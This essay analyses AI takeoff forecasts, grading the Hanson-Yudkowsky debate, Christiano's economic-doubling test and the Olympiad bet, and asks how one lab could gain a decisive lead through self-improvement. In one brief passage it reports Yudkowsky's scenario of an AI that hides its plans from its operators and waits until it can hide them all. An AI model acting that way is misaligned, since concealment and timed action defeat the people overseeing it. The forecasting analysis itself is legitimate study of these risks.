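| Majority, by code | AI writes over half of merged code | Passed at Anthropic by May 2026 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Majority, by research tasks | AI leads over half of research and development | Not passed (26 per cent in September) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
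| Speed-up | Progress twice as fast, mainly because of AI | Disputed; if passed, the faster pace began about October 2025 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Closed loop | A better model without human researchers | Not passed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The entries of 0.50 assume that F and G made the wait for the trigger equally likely.

Under the contribution threshold, the trigger occurred years ago, and the absence of a decisive lead counts heavily against F. But the 0.18 applies only to someone who thought that any contribution by AI, even a few lines of copied code, would give one project a decisive lead with probability 0.8, and it is hard to find anyone who thought so. AI has long helped to build AI, so this kind of self-improvement does not produce a decisive lead in a few years. Yudkowsky's strong and sustained self-improvement is much closer to the speed-up threshold or to the economists' condition.

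The closed-loop threshold has the opposite fault, because a company that keeps one person to approve each training run never passes it, however little that person does. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If companies follow that advice, a forecast tied to the closed loop might never be tested, no matter how fast AI improves.

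### Choosing the threshold afterwards

A defender of the forecast can gain a lot by waiting to see what happens before naming the trigger. Suppose G is true and the chance that one project gains a decisive lead by 2030 is only 10 per cent. Suppose also that the loop has an even chance of closing by then, and that whether it closes doesn't affect the chance of a lead.

A defender who commits to the contribution threshold will be right in 10 cases out of 100 and wrong in 90. One who commits to the closed loop will be right in 5 and wrong in 45, with the other 50 untested. But a defender who waits for the outcome before choosing between them can count any lead as a success, since AI was already contributing, and can call the forecast untested whenever there is no lead and the loop is still open. That gives 10 successes, 45 failures and 45 untested cases. Although the theory is false, the share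 of tested forecasts that come true rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

A critic can also choose the trigger to suit the outcome. Suppose F is true, with an 80 per cent chance of a lead if the loop closes and no chance otherwise. If the loop closes in 50 cases out of 100, the forecast graded by the closed loop is right in 40, wrong in 10 and untested in 50. A critic who switches to the contribution threshold whenever there is no lead counts the 50 untested cases as failures too, so a forecast that is right in 80 per cent of fair tests appears to fail in 60 cases out of 100.

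### Fixing the trigger beforehand

Anthropic set its own threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, the company will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" under two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

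This threshold is far more precise than anything in the 2008 debate, yet people already disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it. The company said in its November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, its interval extends to both sides of 2, and the word "plausibly" is open to interpretation. A written threshold therefore also needs a rule for uncertain measurements and a person or organisation to apply it.

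A usable trigger for a forecast about a decisive lead might be that the industry's best models improve over twelve months at least twice as fast as in any earlier twelve months, after subtracting the effect of faster growth in computing power and staff. A named outside evaluator's central estimate would decide whether this has happened. Measuring the whole industry instead of a single company means that a company can't set off the trigger by adopting a training method others already use. The wording should also cover what happens if companies redact the evidence. The grader could accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing that evidence, or declare the question ambiguous, but must choose before anyone knows which side the choice will help.

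The forecast's time window should start when the pace of progress rose, not when the evaluator reports the increase. Anthropic's progress sped up in about October 2025, and METR's report came out more than a year later. A lead that took only weeks to develop could appear long before anyone had confirmed the trigger.

The forecaster has to derive the time allowed for a lead from her own theory, but she doesn't have to choose a single deadline. She might give a decisive lead a 30 per cent chance within six months of the trigger, 60 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within five. If no lead appears, her quadratic losses at those dates are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.64, so her record gets worse gradually and she cannot keep extending the deadline. A critic who gave 2, 5 and 10 per cent would have losses of 0.01 or less. If a lead appears after four months and lasts, her losses are 0.49, 0.16 and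 0.04, against 0.96, 0.90 and 0.81 for the critic.

A forecaster who isn't sure which threshold matters can give a probability for each. She might put the chance of a decisive lead within two years at 2 per cent after AI first contributes to AI research, 10 per cent after it writes most of the code, 40 per cent after the pace of progress doubles, and 80 per cent after a company builds a model without its researchers. If she had made these forecasts in 2022, a grader could already score the first but would have to wait until 2028 to score the second. The fourth would remain untriggered until a company builds such a model.

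## Predictions from the 2008 debate that could be graded without the trigger

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how people would reach powerful AI, including how much hardware it would take, as well as about what would follow self-improvement. We can grade their claims about reaching powerful AI before the trigger occurs, and the results can make a theory more or less credible even while its main claim is untested.

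A prediction that can be graded without the trigger counts most when it follows from the theory behind the conditional forecast. Suppose someone expects one project to pull ahead because she thinks only a handful of ideas separate today's programs from human-level AI. She should then expect small teams with good ideas to do well against rich teams with large machines. If the rich teams win for fifteen years, she has a reason to doubt that a handful of ideas is enough, and therefore to doubt that one project will pull ahead.

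### The 2023 review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn graded Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the book that collects the debate, about 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013, and graded only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived. The test was whether the years since would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or to someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

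This is a likelihood ratio without the numbers, so it shows whom an outcome favours but not by how much. If Hanson had given an outcome a 90 per cent chance and Yudkowsky 10, the outcome would favour Hanson by nine to one. If they had given it 60 and 50, it would favour him by only 1.2 to one, though a believer in Yudkowsky's view would still be the more surprised. Hanson wrote, in a comment on a list of old predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that he and Yudkowsky reprint, that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same items. Each man's forecasts can serve as the comparison for the other's, but they seldom gave probabilities.

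The grader still has some choice when the text is fixed. 1a3orn had to decide which sentences counted as predictions while already knowing the outcomes, and admits to skimming parts of the book that seemed irrelevant.

### Knowledge entered by hand

Cyc is a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts about the world in a logical notation. For instance, "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineers, and the program draws conclusions from millions of such links. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules for a while and then stalled. He concluded that it stalled because it knew too little.

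Hanson found this plausible. He admired the size of Cyc's database and wrote that serious AI projects would import it if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought. In a comment under his post, he added that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc, he thought, would be left with a little simple mathematics and no knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that a person would also lose the ability to converse if somebody replaced every word he spoke or heard with a random one.

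1a3orn judges Yudkowsky the clear winner on Cyc. Hanson expected Cyc to come first, but language models learned to use ordinary writing without its help. Progress since 2023 has strengthened the case for that grade.

Hanson had used Cyc to argue against a runaway lead. He reasoned that if stored knowledge matters more than a program's design, a team with a clever new design is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else. Cyc's failure removes his favourite example, but it shows only that one way of collecting knowledge doesn't work, not that a single team would find one that does, or keep it to itself. The result is therefore better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of AI projects than about his forecast of a lead.

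### AI before brain emulations

Hanson thought brain emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky expected AI first. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky's position looked far more accurate by 2023, because AI was well on its way and emulations seemed as distant as they had in 2008. Yudkowsky gets only a little credit for this, since both men had said their dates were very uncertain. AI has moved much further ahead since then, so his grade should be somewhat better now, even though the period Hanson named for emulations only begins in 2028.

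Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky quite predicted the technology that succeeded. Hanson contrasted brain emulations with hand-coded AI, but programmers now write a fairly short training program and the system learns most of its abilities from data. Yudkowsky was dismissive of large, simple neural networks.

Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1 per cent, partly because he thought emulations would probably come first. AI is now almost certain to come first, so his estimate should rise, even though nobody has learned anything new about takeovers.

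### Computing power against algorithms

Yudkowsky thought that the quality of an AI's algorithms mattered far more than the size of its computer. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, though he said this estimate had "no real numbers behind it". In the 2011 debate he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe the scenario he had in mind, in which a small team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

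After the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, with new designs adding little.

1a3orn calls Yudkowsky "quite wrong" here, on perhaps the central trend in AI since 2012, the growth in computing power used for training. That year a neural network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. Its makers had written their code for graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network than before in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 that computing power doubled about every six months, an increase of about 65,000 times that a reader who trusted Yudkowsky would not have expected.

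Several commenters thought this was too harsh. One pointed out that algorithms were improving faster than computing power was growing. Another argued that researchers in 2008 who were sent only modern chips might eventually have invented modern methods, but that researchers sent only the modern papers would probably have made rapid progress on the hardware they had. A third noted that an ordinary laptop could already run a language model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. 1a3orn answered that the laptop models were much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, and that Yudkowsky had meant the desktops of 2008.

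Yudkowsky's explanation is that researchers use huge amounts of computing power because they aren't clever enough to manage without it. That could be true, since nobody has shown that a human-level mind couldn't fit on an old desktop if somebody knew how to write it. But he was wrong about how people would get to powerful AI.

The grade on the relative importance of hardware and algorithms looks less one-sided now than it did in 2023. In Cotra's model of AI's contribution to research, algorithms account for at least half of past progress. Small models have also improved a great deal. But developers still train the best models on enormous clusters, and often train small models on the output of large ones. Hanson still wins on whether powerful AI would need a lot of hardware, but the argument over which input matters more is close to a draw.

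This result counts heavily against the basement scenario, in which a small team builds an AI that rapidly improves itself. If an AI needs 100,000 chips to do useful research on itself and the team has ten, the team needs 10,000 times as many. Even if it doubled its supply every month, getting them would take more than 13 months, and somebody would surely notice.

If a company owns 100,000 chips and its AI finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the hardware, the company immediately has the equivalent of a million chips. So although the need for hardware rules out the small team, a large one could still pull ahead. That need may even help the large team, because only a few rivals can afford to compete, and Hanson's own list of conditions for a wide gap included unequal resources.

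The speed of a takeoff is a separate question. If each further gain requires more chips, a company has to wait for factories and power stations to be built, and a takeoff lasting weeks becomes hard to believe. If better algorithms are enough, the company can at first keep making gains on the chips it already has. The history of AlexNet and its successors doesn't settle which of these will hold, because people could always buy more chips in those years.

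### What people already know

Hanson thought that humans are powerful mainly because of the books, habits, tools and institutions they have accumulated. In 2011 he imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more to build on, and that an AI in a basement would have the same disadvantage.

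Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have brains with almost the same parts as ours and millions of years of experience as chimpanzees, yet contribute nothing to science. He thought a mind with the right design could produce knowledge so quickly that its late start would hardly matter.

This was part of why he later cited AlphaGo Zero as support. It had studied no human games, so centuries of human expertise had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a tool for one narrow task could improve quickly without human knowledge. 1a3orn adds that DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II, which is more like the real world than Go, did need human games to get started. Developers also train language models such as GPT-4 on a significant share of everything people have written.

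1a3orn declined to name a winner, but said that Hanson deserved a little credit if language models mattered more for general AI than AlphaGo Zero did, and that otherwise perhaps Yudkowsky did. The condition favoring Hanson appears to have been met by late 2026, because the most capable general systems are built on language models.

Christiano had already been willing to judge this point in Hanson's favor. In a comment on the review, he wrote that the most useful systems leaned very heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't create new knowledge. He treated game-playing programs as an exception that people mostly knew about by 2008. His remark about new knowledge is now out of date, since AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved. Developers also rely more than they did in 2023 on training by trial and error and on data generated by other models. Hanson was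 right that AI would have to start from what people know. It is less clear whether AI needs people's knowledge to go much further, and events since 2023 have strengthened Yudkowsky's position on that question.

Even if Hanson won this point completely, it would do little to weaken the forecast of a lead. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that an AI wouldn't have to rediscover everything, because it could "just download it from the Internet". Human knowledge protects the world from a newcomer only if the newcomer can't obtain it, and AI companies have obtained a great deal of it. But their rivals can collect the same public text, so it gives none of them much advantage over the others.

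### How many insights

The disagreement over whether AI needs a few big insights or many small improvements bears most directly on whether one team could gain a decisive lead, and it is also one of the hardest to grade. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would be enough for AI, and said that one or two might let a small project outcompete the world. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. One team could plausibly find the last of ten insights and jump ahead, but it is unlikely to make thousands of improvements alone.

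1a3orn leans towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same two models, arguing that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with far more computing power, and that the many small fixes were the mess that usually surrounds the first system to reach a new level. The commenter expected somebody to get the same performance later from very simple code and perhaps two new ideas. Both readings fit what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote, because neither had said what counts as one insight.

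### Who did better

1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a much better record for Hanson. A reader who gave Cyc a great deal of weight might call it a tie. Two of the verdicts for Hanson concern how easily AI systems can share knowledge and improvements, and Christiano would have given one of them to Yudkowsky.

Counting each verdict separately probably overstates the evidence. If three independent results each favour Hanson by three to one, together they favour him by 27 to one. But the verdicts on computing power, human knowledge and sharing may all come from a single surprise, the success of large, similar neural networks trained on large amounts of data. If someone who knew about that success could have predicted all three results, the results together favour Hanson by only about three to one.

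1a3orn also concluded that Hanson's method mostly did better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson had relied on economic ideas with a record of successful predictions, while Yudkowsky had reasoned from human evolution and brain sizes. That result is a fair reason to take economists' ideas seriously when thinking about a takeoff, but a weaker reason to expect them to hold during one, because Yudkowsky's central argument was that self-improvement adds a feedback loop absent from economic history.

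Some readers thought Hanson came off worse. One felt that Yudkowsky's mistakes could be repaired but didn't know how to defend Hanson's position at all. Others noted that Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. That is not far from how developers now build AI. Another commenter suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about how it turned out after its time has passed.

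Christiano thought it would be reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions. Hanson still believed the decisive period was fairly far off, and Yudkowsky believed it was close but that a lot would change before the intelligence explosion. This is a good reason not to declare a final winner, but predictions about the years before the trigger, such as how much hardware AI would need by now, should still be graded. A grader can record the result so far and revise it if things change.

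Yudkowsky later recalled arguing that fairly simple designs could handle many kinds of task, while Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many separate skills. In Yudkowsky's view, systems like GPT-3 turned out to be even simpler and more general than he had claimed. 1a3orn searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making and could not find it. The closest passages say that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but not that its design would be simple.

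Even if Yudkowsky's memory is accurate, he could have been closer than Hanson and still wrong. If Hanson's position was 3 on some scale, Yudkowsky's was 7 and the truth was 10, Yudkowsky was closer but still missed by three. His miss also affects the main forecast. He wrote that he could now imagine people scaling up a system to human level or beyond without self-improvement or the other tricks he had once thought necessary for fast gains. He also found it more plausible than before that AI would stay for a while at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent. So the surprise he counts as a win also led him to expect that more might happen before the trigger, and perhaps that the trigger would take longer to occur.

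## Useful AI before any takeoff as a test of sudden-jump theories

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a post introducing his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he wrote that the disagreement about takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before powerful general AI exists. He thinks weaker systems will have radically changed the world by then, while believers in a fast takeoff think something will make weaker systems far less useful. If he has described the disagreement correctly, people can test part of it before self-improvement starts.

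### Why the economy should change first

Christiano argues that before anyone can build an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody can probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one should produce almost as much economic growth and military advantage, and investors will notice this. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. So somebody builds and sells the weaker system first, and the strongest AI arrives in an economy that weaker AI has already changed.

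Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expects it to double over eight years before it doubles in two. An eight-year doubling takes growth of about 9 per cent a year, and a two-year doubling takes 41 per cent. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it is not slow by Bostrom's standards. AI Impacts, a research project that compared the test with economic history, notes that Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and used "moderate" for those lasting months or years.

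Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans poses a problem for Christiano's view. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both, whereas AI companies try to make their products useful and would find such a change early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it opens one, but few companies would make that mistake. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a modest change in design can produce many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

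### Thresholds and permits

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that a small change in an AI's abilities could abruptly change its behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would wait, but it might act once it could hide all of them.

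Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep economic growth on its usual path until an AI was powerful enough to bypass governments. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He made the same point about houses and self-driving cars.

Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and much else, and that some governments might block this, but probably not all. He also thought that if a world-ending AI could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year sometimes should too. In a follow-up conversation a few days later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would behave like an invention or an industry. Christiano argued that inventions start small. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much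 better before it mattered, and aviation became an industry as aeroplanes improved. He considered the atomic bomb the nearest thing to an exception, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars. His best guess was that DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which he attributed to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment in a field does not mean anyone is investing in the right part of it. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on ways to travel. Companies could likewise put a trillion dollars into AI while a small team outside that effort built the decisive prototype.

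### What Yudkowsky ruled out

Yudkowsky allowed that AI might become very useful before any takeoff. Christiano asked whether it would surprise him if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years' time without any dramatic general AI. "Mildly but not too surprising," he answered, and suggested that by then people might see self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry of companion chatbots. He did say, in the follow-up with Christiano and colleagues, that GPT-3 had very few applications, and compared it to a self-driving car that copes with 99 per cent of situations and is almost worthless, but he was judging only that model.

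| Development before powerful general AI | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a big deal | Mildly surprising | Has happened |
| World output grows 10 per cent in a year because of AI | Allowed, but would favour Christiano | Has not happened |
| AI earns trillions of dollars a year and attracts similar investment | "Pretty darn prohibited" | Revenue is well short of this |
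| World output doubles in four years | Confident that it will not happen | Has not happened |

He made predictions about money and growth, but did not predict that AI would be useless. He declined to make predictions about much else. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved enormously in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

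Christiano objected that someone with so few expectations can't later claim events proved him right. As an invented example, suppose Yudkowsky had given stagnation, steady progress and a leap a one-third chance each, and Christiano had given steady progress two thirds. Steady progress would then favour Christiano by two to one, even though it wouldn't contradict anything Yudkowsky had said.

Christiano took more of a risk. He suggested that Codex's annual sales would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year, which gives less than $320 million after five doublings. Sales of coding assistants are now far above that, so his forecast was too low. This is not much of a success for Yudkowsky, though, because he had allowed for almost any outcome.

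### Useful, smooth and visible in world output

People in this debate often treat three observations about AI as one: that it is useful, that it has improved smoothly, and that it has or hasn't changed economic growth. Each has its own likelihood ratio.

AI is clearly useful. More than a billion people use it, and it writes most of the new code at Anthropic. Suppose the chance of AI being this useful by now was 0.9 on Christiano's theory and about 0.4 on Yudkowsky's, as a rough reading of "mildly surprising". The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, which would move someone from even odds to a probability of 0.69 for Christiano's theory. On a theory that AI has no value until it takes off, the chance would be perhaps 0.05, and the ratio in favor of Christiano's theory would be 18.

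Progress has also been fairly smooth, roughly as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", with a large effect on the speed of coding well before any takeoff. The doubling of Anthropic's pace since late 2025 is substantial, but it is not a leap from useless to superhuman. But smooth progress so far favours Christiano only weakly over a theory with a sudden jump at a threshold, because the uranium pile in Yudkowsky's analogy would also grow smoothly until it went critical. Yudkowsky also agreed, when Christiano described his expectations, that primitive systems able to write simple games would come before dangerous ones.

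AI has not visibly changed economic growth. World output still grows at about 3 per cent a year, while doubling in four years would require 19 per cent. The large gains in output per worker are inside AI companies, and even there they are hard to measure. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an industry with $100 billion in revenue accounts for less than a thousandth of it.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay normal until the end, so normal growth today fits his theory well. It also fits Christiano's if powerful AI is still far away. Suppose the chance of normal growth in 2026 is 0.95 on Yudkowsky's theory. If powerful AI is coming in 2040, the chance on Christiano's theory might be about 0.9, and the observation barely favors either theory. If it is coming in 2028, the chance on Christiano's theory might be 0.2, and the observation favors Yudkowsky's theory by nearly five to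 one. Today's growth figures are therefore evidence against the view of a critic of fast takeoff who expects superintelligence soon.

If growth jumped to 19 per cent a year at the start of 2027, output would complete a four-year doubling at the end of 2030. Output could complete one by the end of 2028, counting 2025 and 2026 at 3 per cent each, but only if it grew 37 per cent in each of the next two years. If the economy exploded before either date, as it might if Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence by late 2027 were correct, Christiano would lose by his own test even though AI had been useful for years. He said in 2021 that his prediction would be wrong if the world were transformed by 2025.

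### When smooth progress counts as fast

Christiano's test can also classify a perfectly smooth takeoff as fast. An unsigned comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to explain when this happens. The comment is apparently by Christiano, since the writer describes the original forecast as his own. In the model, AI can do all the same work as people, so world output is the sum of what the two produce, and AI's output triples every year.

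If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI starts that year producing as much as people do. If people produce one unit, the total goes from 2 to about 4. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of a unit and people, whose output grows 3 per cent a year, produced about 0.89. The total therefore rose from about 0.9 to 2 over those four years, so a four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began, and the takeoff counts as slow.

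If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces half as much as people, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total rose by only about 70 per cent over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast. Neither case involves a jump, and they differ only in whether AI's output triples or quadruples each year.

The commenter expected the takeoff to be slowed considerably because, in practice, people and AI do different things well and produce more together than separately. Another participant thought the effect would be negligible. The commenter put AI's revenue at that time in the billions of dollars, perhaps multiplying by two to four each year. If it started at $3 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over seven years. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of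 trillions before AI transformed the world. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether to expect a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. But almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10 per cent to the most abrupt scenarios, which he called "teleportation". If a one-year doubling of world output came just before a four-year doubling, Christiano's forecast would therefore be wrong, but the result would give little support to Yudkowsky's theory of sudden jumps.

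### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually gave different probabilities for the same event, an AI becoming able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for school students. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent, and the chance that one could solve the hardest problem at 4 per cent. Yudkowsky had put his probability of gold at "at least 16%".

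Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting slightly different events. Yudkowsky wrote about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano required the AI to exist before the contest and to keep to its time limits. Christiano said, in detailed rules he posted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would probably have raised his forecast to 10 per cent if attempts on the 2025 problems had been allowed until the end of the year.

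In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both reached gold. Each company's system scored 35 out of 42, solving every problem except the sixth (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the problem that was hardest by his rule, so the event he had given a 4 per cent chance did not occur at that contest.

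The result favours Yudkowsky slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky a weight of 0.67. With Christiano's 10 per cent for the looser wording, the ratio would be 1.6 and the weight 0.62. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Both men thought gold unlikely. A commenter who gave it 30 per cent, on what he described as just an intuition, did better than either, with a probability almost twice Yudkowsky's and nearly four times Christiano's.

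Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Combined with his 8 per cent forecast for gold, this means he thought gold had about a 13 per cent chance if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6 per cent if it wasn't. His reason was that a win would suggest progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling.

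He also explained why the result would be little evidence of whether progress is continuous in important fields. Few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, and there was little money in it, so rapid progress there was consistent with his theory. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a disagreement closer to their main dispute that they could bet on, but found none.

The medal is also a crude measure. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A slightly different set of problems could have changed the medal without any change in the AI. DeepMind had also reached silver a year earlier, so AI did not go from failure to gold in a single contest.

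The forecast is therefore relevant mainly to how fast AI is progressing. It is indirectly relevant to takeoff, because the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time the economy has to complete a four-year doubling before then.

### Which sudden jumps remain possible

The existence of useful AI before any takeoff refutes the version of the theory in which the first useful AI is also the one that takes off. It weakens the version in which general intelligence appears all at once, since systems that can do a wide range of tasks have existed for years without a takeoff. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that models like GPT-3 were general only in a shallow way, and that a deeper kind of generality might still appear suddenly. That view is still tenable, but each new kind of work that AI learns to do leaves less for deeper generality to add.

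Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would have little effect on the economy until very late has held up well so far. AI has become useful to many people without changing world economic growth, as he expected, though Christiano's theory also allows for this if the takeoff is far enough away.

Most of this evidence has little bearing on the version in which the jump begins only with self-improvement. A chatbot that translates letters or helps with homework is about as likely to exist whether or not self-improvement later causes a jump, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. AI that helps with AI research is more relevant, because the two men also disagreed about what would happen there. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field, then double it again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast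 as they were, rather than do almost nothing until it could double its abilities in seconds.

Yudkowsky expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself only very briefly. He wrote that such AI would arrive "a month before" AI that is great at it, or possibly an hour before. Anthropic's progress sped up about fourteen months ago, probably in large part because of AI. Suppose a follower of Yudkowsky gave the mediocre stage a 10 per cent chance of lasting more than a year, and a gradualist gave it 80 per cent. If the stage began fourteen months ago, the evidence favours the gradualist by eight to one, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 11 per cent.

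If today's systems are only tools that help people do research, the stage of mediocre self-improvement has not begun, and the odds of a sudden jump are unchanged. Someone who expects a sudden jump can reasonably take that view, but should say now what mediocre self-improvement would look like, because a stage that lasts a month could end before anyone measures it.

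## What the spread of techniques between laboratories says about later leads

Self-improvement gives a laboratory a lasting lead only if its rivals can't soon get the same improvements. Suppose a laboratory's AI finds a way to train models twice as fast. If a competitor learns the method a week later, the method gives the laboratory only a week's lead. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily such gains would pass from one AI to another, and we can now grade part of that disagreement.

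### Learned content and improved code

Yudkowsky considered how AIs might trade what they had learned and improvements to their programs. He pointed out that nobody could buy a database of ready-made learning and plug it into a new system. Programmers could buy records of chess games, but a chess program still had to do its own learning from them. He thought this was mainly because AI designs varied, but that even AIs with the same design would have trouble. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concepts about it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and wasn't sure it would get easier again before takeoff.

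He argued similarly that an AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. Improvements, and the further improvements they make possible, would therefore tend to stay where they were made.

Hanson thought the variety of AI designs was only a sign that the field was young. He wrote that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious, and he gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail as examples of styles that lost. He expected developers to find sharing easier once AI designs converged. He had already used leaks to explain why the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly than those from the origin of life, after which one form of life seems to have eliminated every other.

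### A conditional without its condition

Yudkowsky's strongest statement about code was conditional. He said that if takeoff came in a world like that of 2008, where the projects aiming at general AI all had "completely incommensurable architectures", any self-improvements would "definitely stay put".

Designs have since converged, with nearly all leading developers using neural networks and most using transformers. Nobody can now test whether improvements would have spread between the incompatible projects of 2008, so the conditional looks void rather than refuted. It could become relevant again only if designs diverged before a takeoff, perhaps because laboratories kept new ones secret for years.

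Yudkowsky therefore shouldn't lose points for this conditional, but the forecast of a decisive lead loses some support. Incompatible designs were one of his reasons for expecting gains to stay inside one project, and that reason no longer applies. In November 2008 he also listed design differences among the things that widen the gap between competitors, which implies that convergence should narrow it. Hanson gets credit for predicting the convergence.

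The claim that sharing is hard doesn't depend on a takeoff, and 1a3orn's 2023 review graded the dispute over it in Hanson's favour for both content and code. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech, text and images. Developers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another. They can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what each has learned.

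Several commenters still gave Yudkowsky part of the point. Christiano would have judged the question of learned content in his favor, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which he thought would be very surprising if Hanson were right. Another commenter thought two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's outputs. A third replied that averaging weights works for language models too, but agreed that the models need a common starting point and similar early training. Most large models from different companies have neither. 1a3orn suspected that developers had little reason to try harder to transfer knowledge between models, since the models learn from nearly the same text and know nearly the same things.

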